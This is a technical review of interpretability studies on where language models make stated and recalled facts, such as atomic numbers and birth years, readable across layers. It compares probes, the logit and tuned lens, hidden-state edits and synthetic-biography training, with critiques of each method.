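In their most interesting experiment, Lei and Cooper tested whether they could construct a hidden state for an element the model hadn't processed, and whether the model would then give the right atomic number. This test doesn't rely on a probe's score.

They began by giving each element a position in a simple geometric space. One option is a straight line, with the atomic number r as the only coordinate. Another is a spiral:

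(cos θ, sin θ, r), with θ = 2π × group / 18

On this spiral, elements in the same group sit directly above one another, and height increases with atomic number. In a second spiral, (r cos θ, r sin θ, r), the turns get wider towards the top.

For example, to build a hidden state for magnesium, they left magnesium out and compressed the hidden states of the other 49 elements to 30 dimensions with PCA. They fitted a linear map from these dimensions to the positions on the spiral, then ran it backwards to find the shift that should move the average hidden state of the 49 elements to magnesium's position. They inserted this shifted state at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the hidden state at the last word of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element".

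They repeated this for each of the 50 elements. The earlier version gives these results:

| Geometric space | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Atomic number, group and period as plain coordinates | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral of constant width, shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
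| Straight line, shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, ordinary numbers in place of elements | 48% | −0.49 |

The shuffled line came within 2 of the true number about 10% of the time, as random guesses between 1 and 50 would. The spirals did much better for elements left out of the fit, so the middle layers must represent elements in a way that varies fairly regularly with atomic number and group. Correct angles also matter, since the spiral with shuffled angles did worse than the plain line even though it still had the correct atomic numbers.

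The case for a spiral in particular is weaker because it depends on the measure. The straight line has the highest R². The spirals gave more answers close to the truth but also more large errors, perhaps because a slight error can put an answer on the wrong turn of the spiral, in the right group but 8 or 18 elements away. Lei and Cooper prefer the threshold of 2 because large numerical differences mean little in the model's output space, where the vector for "10" is closer to "40" than to "21". With only 50 elements, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the ranking among the better spaces is uncertain. One space that combined the widening circle with the period, but lacked a spiral's steady climb, reached 62%.

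The last row of the table is a control with the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number". Lei and Cooper count it as a failure, which is consistent with its R². But its 48% is higher than the straight line's result for elements, so an 18-step spiral has some use for ordinary numbers.

When they repeated the edit at other layers, the error fell until about layer 20 of 80 and stayed fairly stable until layer 30. It then rose sharply because the model began to output words instead of numbers. The edit worked best at roughly 25% to 38% of the model's depth, close to the range where Heinzerling and Inui could change birth years most consistently. By these layers, the hidden state already contains something that determines the model's numerical answer.

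### Where "12" appears

The atomic number appears in later layers with the logit lens than with a linear probe. Lei and Cooper ran Llama 3 8B on "The atomic number of Mg is" and applied the model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer. The token "12" entered the fifty most probable tokens only in the later layers. Other tokens that the model produced as it continued the text, such as spaces, "and" and "since", tended to enter earlier.

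This example is a single prompt, but the later version reports the same pattern with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens adds a linear correction to each layer before it applies the output layer. Researchers train the correction to make each layer's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible, which allows for middle layers that may use a different format.

So a probe finds the atomic number in the middle layers, and the output layer finds it only near the end. Both can be right, because they multiply the hidden state by different vectors. The probe computes w · h + b, where researchers have chosen w to predict atomic numbers at that particular layer. The logit lens gives each token t in the vocabulary a score:

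score(t) = uₜ · norm(h)

Here uₜ is the token's fixed vector in the output layer, and norm rescales the hidden state as the model does before it produces an answer. Training fits the vectors uₜ to the last layer, and earlier layers need not use the same directions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that hidden states have three entries and we ignore the rescaling. The probe's weights are (50, 0, 0), the output vector for "12" is (0, 5, 0), and the output vector for "the" is (0, 0, 3).

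| Layer | Hidden state | Probe's prediction | Score for "12" | Score for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (0.24, 0, 1) | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Late | (0.24, 1, 1) | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The first entry holds the value throughout, but the output layer ignores that entry. A later layer has to read the first entry and write to the second before the model can output "12". The probe therefore measures whether the value can be decoded from the hidden state at all, while the lens measures whether the output layer can already turn that state into the right token.

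A probe can pick up a correlated attribute or a value that the model never uses, whereas the lens can miss information that the model does use, as it did in the work of Geva and colleagues. The rebuilt elements also suggest that the lens can miss such information, since a change at layer 20 of 80 was enough to determine the answer. The tuned lens reduces this risk, but it is trained to predict ordinary text, not to find atomic numbers.

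A probe can also read a value that never reaches the model's output, as in the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, although models with less accurate probes also tended to answer less accurately there. Values that appear late in the logit lens should therefore be counted separately from values that never appear.

### Answers that never reach the top ten

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, applied the logit lens on a much larger scale, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a misconception. For each question, he found the shallowest layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked among the top ten. He counted tokens that never reached the top ten together with those that first reached it at the final layer, assigning both to the final layer.

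| Model | Layers | Answers that did not appear before the final layer | Average first layer of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 27.1% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 71.0% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 77.7% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 85.9% | 23 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 89.8% | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 14 |

Gao's summary gives the range as 26.8% to 93.4%, with a slightly different figure for Mistral. He calls the pattern "late crystallization" and concludes that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

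The last column is not in his paper but follows from his averages. In Mistral 7B, for example, the average over all questions was layer 26.3. Since 27.1% of answers count as layer 32, the average m for the others satisfies

26.3 = 0.271 × 32 + 0.729 × m

which gives m ≈ 24. In five of the six models, the answers that appeared early did so at about 72% to 82% of depth on average. In Pythia, the figure was only 43%, though it rests on few questions.

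The percentages are probably high more because the models answer wrongly than because correct answers appear late. In a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, the three models that Gao scored preferred the correct answer only 19% to 22% of the time. If a model is going to repeat a misconception, there is no reason to expect the first token of the correct answer to appear at any layer.

The problem shows up in Gao's control task, which applies the same measure to models labeling the sentiment of a sentence. The share of late answers fell to 0.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.0% in Mistral, which Gao takes as evidence that late crystallization is specific to facts. But it was 100% in Pythia and Gemma, which he attributes to their inability to do the task without examples. A model that can't produce the right answer therefore gets the highest possible score for late crystallization. On TruthfulQA,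 the share was 85.9% for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 37.3% for an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning may have moved answers to earlier layers, or the model may have got more of them right.

Gao also repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with a tuned lens. The share of late answers was almost identical, at 85.7%, and he concludes that the late answers are not an artifact of the logit lens. However, the average first layer over all questions fell from 27.3 to 25.1. By the same calculation as before, the early answers first appeared around layer 8 on average with the tuned lens and around layer 23 with the logit lens.

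Some of the very early appearances could be luck. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions in early layers are mostly frequent tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. A correct answer that begins with a common word could therefore enter the top ten at layer 8 before the model has retrieved anything.

The same paper finds that when a factual answer spans several tokens, the first token takes more layers to appear than the rest. The depth at which a number appears therefore depends on the tokeniser. Llama 3 encodes "12" as one token, so the lens tracks the whole number. Llama 2 splits it into digits, so the lens tracks "1", which could also begin 10 or 18, and the model predicts the "2" at the next position, after the first digit is fixed.

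Trained readouts do not always work at much earlier layers than the lens. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports that linear readouts of recalled facts work best at about 50% to 80% of depth, which overlaps with the 72% to 82% calculated from Gao's averages. The comparison is rough because the 50% to 80% range covers the layers where a readout works best, not the first layers where it works.

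Gao concludes that answers a model can compute become explicit in earlier layers than answers it has memorised. In Qwen2.5 7B, answers to questions about logical falsehoods first appeared at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while answers about history, psychology and weather always first appeared at layer 28.

But an average of 28.0 with no variation means only that none of the correct answers appeared before the final layer, and the model may have got many of these questions wrong. Answers about logic may also start with "yes" or "no" more often, and these tokens can reach the top ten because of the question's form alone. A fairer comparison would include only questions the model answers correctly and would match the answers by their first token. Lei and Cooper met the first condition fairly well by choosing elements their models knew, but all their numbers were recalled.

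## Synthetic biographies: how training decides where a fact can be read

When a probe reads a real person's birth year from their name, it may be relying on the era the name suggests, and nobody knows exactly what the training data contained about that person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing people and training models from scratch on their biographies. They found that a model can recite a biography almost perfectly even when a probe can read hardly any of it from the person's name. Whether a probe could read the facts from the name depended on how many ways the training text presented them.

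### A hundred thousand invented people

Each of the 100,000 synthetic people has a unique name and five attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major and employer), all drawn independently at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is determined by the employer. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography starts with her birth date, October 2, 1996, and names her employer, Meta Platforms, in the fifth sentence.

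Because the attributes are drawn independently, a person's name doesn't help guess the others. The best blind guess is right 8.3% of the time for the birth month and 1.5% for the first token of the employer.

The main model had 12 layers and 124 million parameters. It trained on each person's biography about 540 times, until it could predict the attributes in the text with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% of these correctly. They attribute its best result, 33% on birth dates, to the birth date always being the first attribute after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the data.

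Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order. The number of training steps was the same, so each person still appeared about 540 times, or about 108 times per version. Extra repetition therefore can't explain the improvement.

### Two probes on the last layer

Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes to find out where the attributes become readable. The position-based probe reads the hidden state at six positions in a biography, each just before an attribute. One such position is "at" in "She had a professional role at". At each position, linear classifiers predict all the attributes that the biography hasn't mentioned yet. The query-based probe gives the model only a full name between a start token and an end token, and reads the hidden state at the end token.

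Both probes use only the last hidden layer (layer 12 of 12), so their results show at which token an attribute is readable, but not at which layer it first becomes readable.

The probes are also not purely linear. The transformer layers stay frozen, but the researchers add a small trainable change to the embeddings:

E′ = E + AB

E is the original embedding table, with 50,256 rows (one per token) and 768 columns. For the position-based probe, A has two columns and B has two rows, so training can shift the embeddings along only two directions. This rank-2 update adds 102,048 trainable numbers. The query-based probe uses a rank-16 update, with 816,384 trainable numbers, because a bare name is quite different from the text the model was trained on.

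With so many extra parameters, the probe might compute part of the answer itself. It can't produce the attributes without information from the model, though, because the position-based probe had the same additions and scored close to chance on the model trained on single biographies.

The table shows the position-based probe's accuracy at the first place, before the biography has mentioned any attribute. The probe predicts the first token of the birth city or university. Always guessing the most common first token would be right 2.5% of the time for cities and 37.0% for universities. The university figure is probably so high because many of the names start with "University".

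| Training text for each person | Birth city | University | Questions answered correctly after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography | 5.9% | 38.0% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 44.0% | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 58.0% | 71.5% | 70% |
| Five wordings, random order | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |

The accuracy of the query-based probe also closely followed the share of questions that the fine-tuned models answered correctly.

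The scores for shuffled biographies are a little flattering. In one-sixth of them, the attribute in question is the next thing the model has to write, which makes it easy to read. With a single shuffled biography per person, the probe identified the birth month 26.1% of the time, about three times chance. But a probe that is perfect in the easy cases and guesses blindly in the rest would score

1/6 + 5/6 × 0.083 ≈ 0.236

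So the probe could read very little about the month beforehand, and the fine-tuned model answered only 4.4% of the questions. The 100% scores in the last row of the table can't come from the easy cases alone.

The birth date is the only numerical attribute, and the probes predict only its first token, the month. The full date has 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible values, more than the 50,000 people in the probe's training set. The researchers could have probed the year alone, which has only 200 values, but the paper reports no such test, so its results don't show whether the invented birth years lie along an ordered direction, as the dates of real people do.

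### Reciting without using the name

In the model trained on single biographies, the probe's accuracy for the employer was 1.2% just before the birth city, 1.3% before the university and 2.4% before the major. It rose to 99.5% just before the employer itself.

Training only requires the model to predict each token from the text before it. If the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and major, the model can rely on those instead of the name. With 13.4 million possible combinations of birth date and birth city for 100,000 people, fewer than 1% share both with someone else. A rule like "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, so works at Meta", which Allen-Zhu and Li call "flawed logic", makes no sense as knowledge about the world but predicts the training text almost perfectly.

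A question about Anya's employer contains her name but not her birth date or city, so the rule doesn't apply. A probe at the name fails for the same reason. The link to Meta is still in the weights, and the model uses it whenever the prompt contains the earlier sentences of her biography.

If the wording and order vary, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model must predict it from the name alone. The model therefore does best by linking every attribute to the name. The account that early layers enrich a name with stored facts thus applies only to facts that training has linked to that name.

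Perhaps the employer was readable at the name in a middle layer but no longer in the last. Lei and Cooper found that probes can lose information in late layers when the next token doesn't require it. The fine-tuning results count against this explanation, since the model could probably have learned during fine-tuning to pass such information on to the answer. Making small trainable changes to the attention layers didn't help the probe much either. But the paper reports no probes on the middle layers.

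Just before the employer appeared in the text, the probe for the city where a person works was already right 69.1% of the time, compared with 14.8% for blind guessing. The model was about to write the employer, which determines the city, so the probe may have done its own lookup from employer to city.

Whether a model links a fact to a name also depends on how the training data presents other people. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, accuracy was 4.4% for people with one shuffled biography each. It rose to 86.8% for the same people when the training data also included another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, even though the first group's biographies were unchanged and the fine-tuning questions were only about the second group.

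Memorised facts can also become retrievable with very little fine-tuning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token. Given only the first name, the model assigned the second a probability near zero. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 50 pairs with a meaningful prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After this, it reached 76% accuracy on pairs it had memorised but not seen in this form.

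This can be reconciled with the single-biography failure because Wu and colleagues placed the answer right after the name and the token, so the model had no other attributes to rely on. Their model had also already learned from ordinary text how questions relate to facts.

### How often a fact occurs in real text

Retraining a large model to test each fact is too expensive, so Merullo, Smith and colleagues (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025) used natural differences in how often facts appear in training data. They studied OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose data is public. For 24 relations, including the birth years and election years of presidents, they counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, appeared together in it.

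They then measured how well a linear map approximates the model's route from the subject to the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the last-layer state from which the model produces its answer. The researchers calculate W and b from the model's own derivatives, averaged over eight examples of a relation, rather than fitting them to labelled answers as they would for a probe. To test the map, they use it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model should answer, for example, that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They then measure the share of edits that change the answer as intended, which they call causality.

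Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of how often subject and answer occurred together. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together more often than these thresholds:

| Model | Average number of joint occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

(The paper's abstract gives the first two in reverse order.) In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had high causality, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training.

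These are averages over whole relations, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim. They also found that a model can recall some facts without a good linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a text presents facts has little effect on these maps. This is hard to reconcile with the biographies, where 540 repetitions of the same text did not link most attributes to the name. In natural text, a fact that occurs 2,000 times usually appears in many different sentences. Frequency may therefore matter partly because more frequent facts are worded in more ways, and the thresholds may not apply to a fact repeated in identical words.

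The kind of training text may also affect which layers of a model store a fact. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) compares fine-tuning on what it calls narrative and referencing text. Question answering depended on changes in the middle layers after training on narrative text, and on changes in the lowest third of layers after training on referencing text. According to the paper, only the knowledge learned from referencing text generalises. The paper doesn't measure where facts become readable, but a probe can't read a recalled value before the layers that supply it have run.

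### Restoring retrieval at the final token

A model can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned well because of how the prompt ends. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned the 24-layer Pythia-410M on invented countries and capitals. One copy first learned 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another learned the same facts as statements and in four other forms, including questions. Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts only as statements.

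| Prompt about a new fact | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The second stage was identical, so the difference must come from the first. In a separate run with five kinds of facts, the pattern also held for numbers. With a list-style prompt like the last one in the table, the statement-only model got 3.8% of populations and 34.4% of birth years right, while the other model got 99.1% and 98.2%.

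Jang and colleagues then ran the statement-only model on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the hidden state at the final prompt token with one from a prompt ending in "is". Layers are numbered from 0, and each number refers to the state that enters that layer.

| Source of the replacement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the same country | 94.8% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 77.9% |
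| Capital of a different country | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 70.1% |
| Population of a country | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 92.7% | 89.5% | 83.4% | 73.4% | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| Random vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At layer 0, the swap only replaces the colon with "is". By layer 6, a state from a sentence about the weather no longer works, so the useful part of the state includes more than the final word.

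In the second row, a hidden state from a prompt about a different country restores retrieval almost as well as one from the same country, even though it doesn't contain the right capital. The later layers must therefore get the capital from the weights and the rest of the failing prompt. The fact was already available, but the original state at the colon did not lead the model to retrieve it. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect at any layer. The reverse swap, from the list-style prompt into "The capital of X is", cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

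Much of the effect lies along a single direction, the average difference between the final states of "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this direction raised accuracy on the list-style prompt from 0% to 92.1%. For birth years, a direction derived from capitals worked almost as well as one derived from birth years (96.9% versus 97.1%).

These were small models trained on each new fact only about eleven times. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the list-style prompts without help, so models with better pretraining may have less of this problem. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether a probe at the country's name could read the capital when the prompt failed.

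### Stored but not readable

A value that a probe can't read at the name may still be stored in the weights, as the employers were in the model trained on single biographies. A researcher whose probe fails should therefore also prompt the model with the kind of text it probably learned the fact from, and check whether it can fill in the value.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first.

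Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The passage could also help a model guess. Still, when models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, although they may have inferred some of those answers.

Calderon and colleagues also found that the best models stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but recalled far fewer of the rare ones, often by more than 25 percentage points. If a birth-year probe works for famous people but fails for obscure ones, the model may still have stored the obscure people's birth years without linking them firmly to their names.

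## The same kind of fact, stated and recalled

Experiments so far have measured stated and recalled numbers separately, usually in different models and with different prompts. Zhu and colleagues could read a stated number from the first block onwards, while Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for recalled years of death rose through the first half of the network. But Zhu and colleagues probed at the numeral, and Gurnee and Tegmark probed at a name, so the difference may not depend on whether the number was stated or recalled.

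A fair comparison would probe every layer for one attribute, such as population, both when the prompt states it and when the model has to recall it. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is mostly about words rather than numbers, and it covers only parts of the question, such as how the content of a passage spreads through the layers, which parts of the model copy and which recall, and whether a probe can tell copying from recall.

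### Reading the prompt's version of a fact

Layer-by-layer work on facts stated in the context goes back to *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* by Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024). They took 50 well-known facts, such as Mike Flanagan's occupation. For each one, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the true answer (film director) and 100 supporting a false one (graphic designer).

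Llama 2 models then read one passage at a time, followed by the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" At every layer, a linear classifier used the hidden state of a question token to predict whether the passage was true or false. The question never changed, so any signal the classifier used must have come from the passage. The researchers mostly used the chat versions, which followed the passages more reliably. After a false passage, the 13B chat model gave the true answer 6.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the base model.

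They scored the classifier in bits instead of by accuracy, which was often too high to show differences between layers:

information = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about which kind of passage the model received, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains when a linear probe predicts the kind from the hidden state R. If the two kinds of passage are equally common, a perfect probe scores 1 bit.

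At the last token of the question, the score rose with depth. It got high fairly early in the 7B and 13B models, but in the 70B model it rose slowly and dipped in the last few layers. Tokens that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", had the highest scores in the lower layers. In higher layers, tokens such as "Answer" and the colon after it scored higher.

Ju and colleagues attribute this to attention, which can add more of the passage to the question's tokens at each layer and has to bring the answer to the end of the prompt. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by blocking attention.

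Passages about a film director and a graphic designer differ in many words, so a probe trained on a single fact can succeed by telling the two topics apart, without finding the answer. The design also can't detect recall, because whatever the model recalls about Flanagan is the same after every passage and doesn't help the classifier.

In a second experiment, the model had nothing to recall. The passages gave one of four random passwords for "the president's laptop", so a perfect probe would score 2 bits. Ju and colleagues also added up to five irrelevant passages after the password. These are some of the scores at the last token of the question in the 70B chat model, which has 80 layers:

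| Irrelevant passages | Layers 25–29 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45–49 | 50–54 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −0.53 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 0.43 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text interferes with the password in the middle layers. If so, the interference did little harm, since the models still answered almost perfectly. A score below zero means that the probe made confident but wrong predictions on new passages, which can easily happen with 320 training passages and 8,192 entries in each hidden state.

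The emergence depth, where the score first reaches 90% of its best value, is always in layers 45–49, about 60% of the way through the network, with anywhere from zero to five irrelevant passages. It therefore doesn't reflect any of these changes, even though without irrelevant text the probe could already recover more than half of the two bits ten layers earlier.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar curve for recalled facts. It applies a linear readout to the hidden state at the subject to recover the answer, using only facts the model knows. The share of correct readouts is already above zero at layer 0, rises through the middle of the network, and peaks at about 75% of depth in all three models tested on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

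The two curves are about equally compatible with stated facts becoming readable earlier than recalled ones, later, or at the same depth. Stated facts appear to peak a little earlier, but the probes used different models and measured different things. One distinguished among four passwords at the end of a question, and the other tested whether an answer could be read from the state at the subject.

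### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Each attention block contains several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads that contribute most when an answer comes from the prompt and those that contribute most when it comes from the model's weights.

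They used a method that starts from the model's score for its answer and works backwards through the network, giving each head a share of the credit. They did this for questions with a passage containing a false answer, which the model repeated, and for questions without a passage, which the model answered correctly from memory. Each head then gets a score:

D = average credit with a passage − average credit without one

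They call the 100 heads with the highest D in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest D parametric heads.

Switching off the top 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered Llama 3.1's score by between 14% and 64%, depending on the dataset and setting, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Switching off parametric heads made little difference to answers from a passage, but switching off in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into task heads, which process the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the passage. A model answering from memory still has to process the question, so it still needs the task heads.

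The early layers contain a few parametric heads, which may add stored facts to the tokens of the question, somewhat like the enrichment that Geva and colleagues describe. In-context heads dominate the middle layers. Attention to the question contributes most in these middle layers, while attention to the answer in the passage contributes most in deeper layers.

The researchers also intervened on the heads to test their roles, using biographies of 4,255 people that included each person's date of birth, birthplace, education and occupation. The table shows how often each intervention had the intended effect in Llama 3.1.

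| Heads | Intervention | Success | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Insert their output from a question into a biography without one, so that the model answers it | 94.8% | 18.0% |
| Parametric | Insert their output from a prompt about one person into a question about another | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| Retrieval | Increase their attention to a poem title placed in a biography, so that the model copies it | 93.5% | 15.9% |

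The parametric heads had by far the weakest effect. One possible reason is that MLPs supply much of a recalled fact, as Meng and colleagues found, and this study covers only attention heads.

So a stated population and a recalled one probably reach the end of the prompt through partly different attention heads, and perhaps in different layers. But the method exaggerates how separate the two routes are, because it picks out the heads with the most extreme differences and leaves more than 800 others in Llama 3.1 unclassified.

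Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the outputs of the retrieval heads to distinguish copied answers from recalled ones. If we pick one copied and one recalled answer at random, the probe ranks them correctly at least 94% of the time in all three models they tested.

### Predicting where an answer came from

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to experiments that use false passages to distinguish answers drawn from the passage from answers drawn from memory. Because the passage contradicts what the model remembers, a probe might detect how the model resolves the contradiction rather than which source it used.

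They therefore built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source is available at a time. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three named entities from each passage. They used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could name each entity without the passage. If any prompt worked, they removed the entity from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If none did, they left the entity in and removed a different one. Each passage ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called". This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each model.

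The probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of all layers,

h̄ = Σ α(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where training also sets the weights α(ℓ), which add up to 1. Brink and colleagues applied it to two tokens of the answer that the model had generated. They report macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes and is close to accuracy here.

| Model | Layers | F1, first generated token | Layer with most weight | F1, last token of the entity | Layer with most weight |
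|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.919 | 16 | 0.948 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.922 | 19 | 0.958 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.912 | 21 | 0.935 | 18 |

A probe on the last layer alone reached only about 0.84 at the first generated token. In plots of the hidden states at this token, the two classes largely overlap in the early layers and separate from the middle layers onwards. The layer weights show which mixture of layers works best, and they also depend on the size of each layer's hidden states, so the layer with the most weight doesn't show where the classes first become separable.

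The scores look less impressive because the classes differ in other ways. By construction, the model knows the recalled entities, and the copied ones are mostly obscure. The probe reads the answer's tokens, so it could learn to separate famous names from unfamiliar ones. Also, only the copied answers appear earlier in the prompt. The wording of the passages weakly predicts the class too, since Brink and colleagues' text-only classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.65 to 0.67.

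They ran several checks on existing question sets. When a passage contained the answer and the model also knew it, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as copied. This counts against the fame explanation, which would predict the opposite. When the model knew the fact and the passage was unrelated, the probe classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it doesn't just detect that there is a passage. But when the unrelated passage contained the answer word for word, the probe's score fell to 0.724, so it seems to rely partly on repetition. The score of a small neural network fell to 0.541, close to chance.

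Without retraining, the linear probe was 92% to more than 99% accurate on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, and WebQuestions, where the model has to recall it. It scored only 0.77 to 0.81 on a benchmark of contradictory statements, but an earlier probe that other researchers had trained on contradictions scored lower, at 0.64 to 0.76.

Brink and colleagues deliberately left out numbers and dates, so we don't know how well such a probe would work on populations. The probe also predicts only the source of an answer, not its value. Still, if the source can be read this easily, hidden states for stated and recalled facts differ systematically, which could make a probe trained on one kind less accurate on the other.

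### A pointer before the answer

When a prompt contains several facts, the model has to find the right one. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, argues that it does so by order of mention. If so, after the prompt "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear. What does Bob eat?", the hidden state at the end of the prompt would first indicate "the second fact" and would indicate "a pear" only in later layers.

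Zhou's hypothesis describes the hidden state at the last prompt token as

h = c + a(p) + ε

Here c depends on the context and is the same for every question about that context, a(p) is the address of the fact in position p, and ε is a small error. If this is right, switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should change the hidden state by a(2) − a(1), whatever the names and foods are. Zhou calls the average change the ordinal vector.

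In the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the change for new names pointed in almost the same direction as the ordinal vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.93. When Zhou swapped the two facts, the direction reversed. Sentences with two subjects show that the model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When a question asked about such a fact, the hidden state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in more than 96% of cases.

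Adding the ordinal vector also changes the model's answers. In one list, Petra eats buckwheat and Freya eats amaranth. Adding the first-to-second vector to a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Across lists of four facts with new names, this kind of edit produced the intended answer 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama, so the account fits Qwen much better than Llama. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences, Llama's success rate was 14.0%.

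To find the block at which the answer replaces the pointer, Zhou copied the whole hidden state at the last token from one prompt into another with different names and foods. The model should answer with the food at the same position in the new list if the state contains only a pointer, and with the food from the original prompt if it contains the answer. Gemma switched abruptly between blocks 22 and 23. The ordinal vector still worked in 44.3% of cases at block 22 but never at block 23, where the first token of the old answer appeared in 67.0% of cases.

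Even then, the hidden state may hold only the first token. In one example, the model produced "baked apple crumble", which begins with the first word of the old answer and ends with the new one. Most tokenisers split population figures into several tokens, so a probe at the end of the prompt might find the first digits of 173,026 but not the rest, which the model could retrieve from the prompt after it has started to answer.

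A recalled fact has no position in the prompt, so this kind of pointer can't apply to it. A stated fact has a position, but its value may still reach the end of the prompt late, even though its digits are in the input. Zhou studied facts about food and similar things and didn't fit probes for values, so this remains a prediction for numbers.

### A matched set of prompts

An experiment on populations could combine the useful parts of these studies. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) offers a precedent for the prompts, though it studies a method for storing passages in add-ons to a model's weights. It uses invented people and places, checks that the original model answers questions about them only at chance level, and edits other passages to contradict facts the model can recall.

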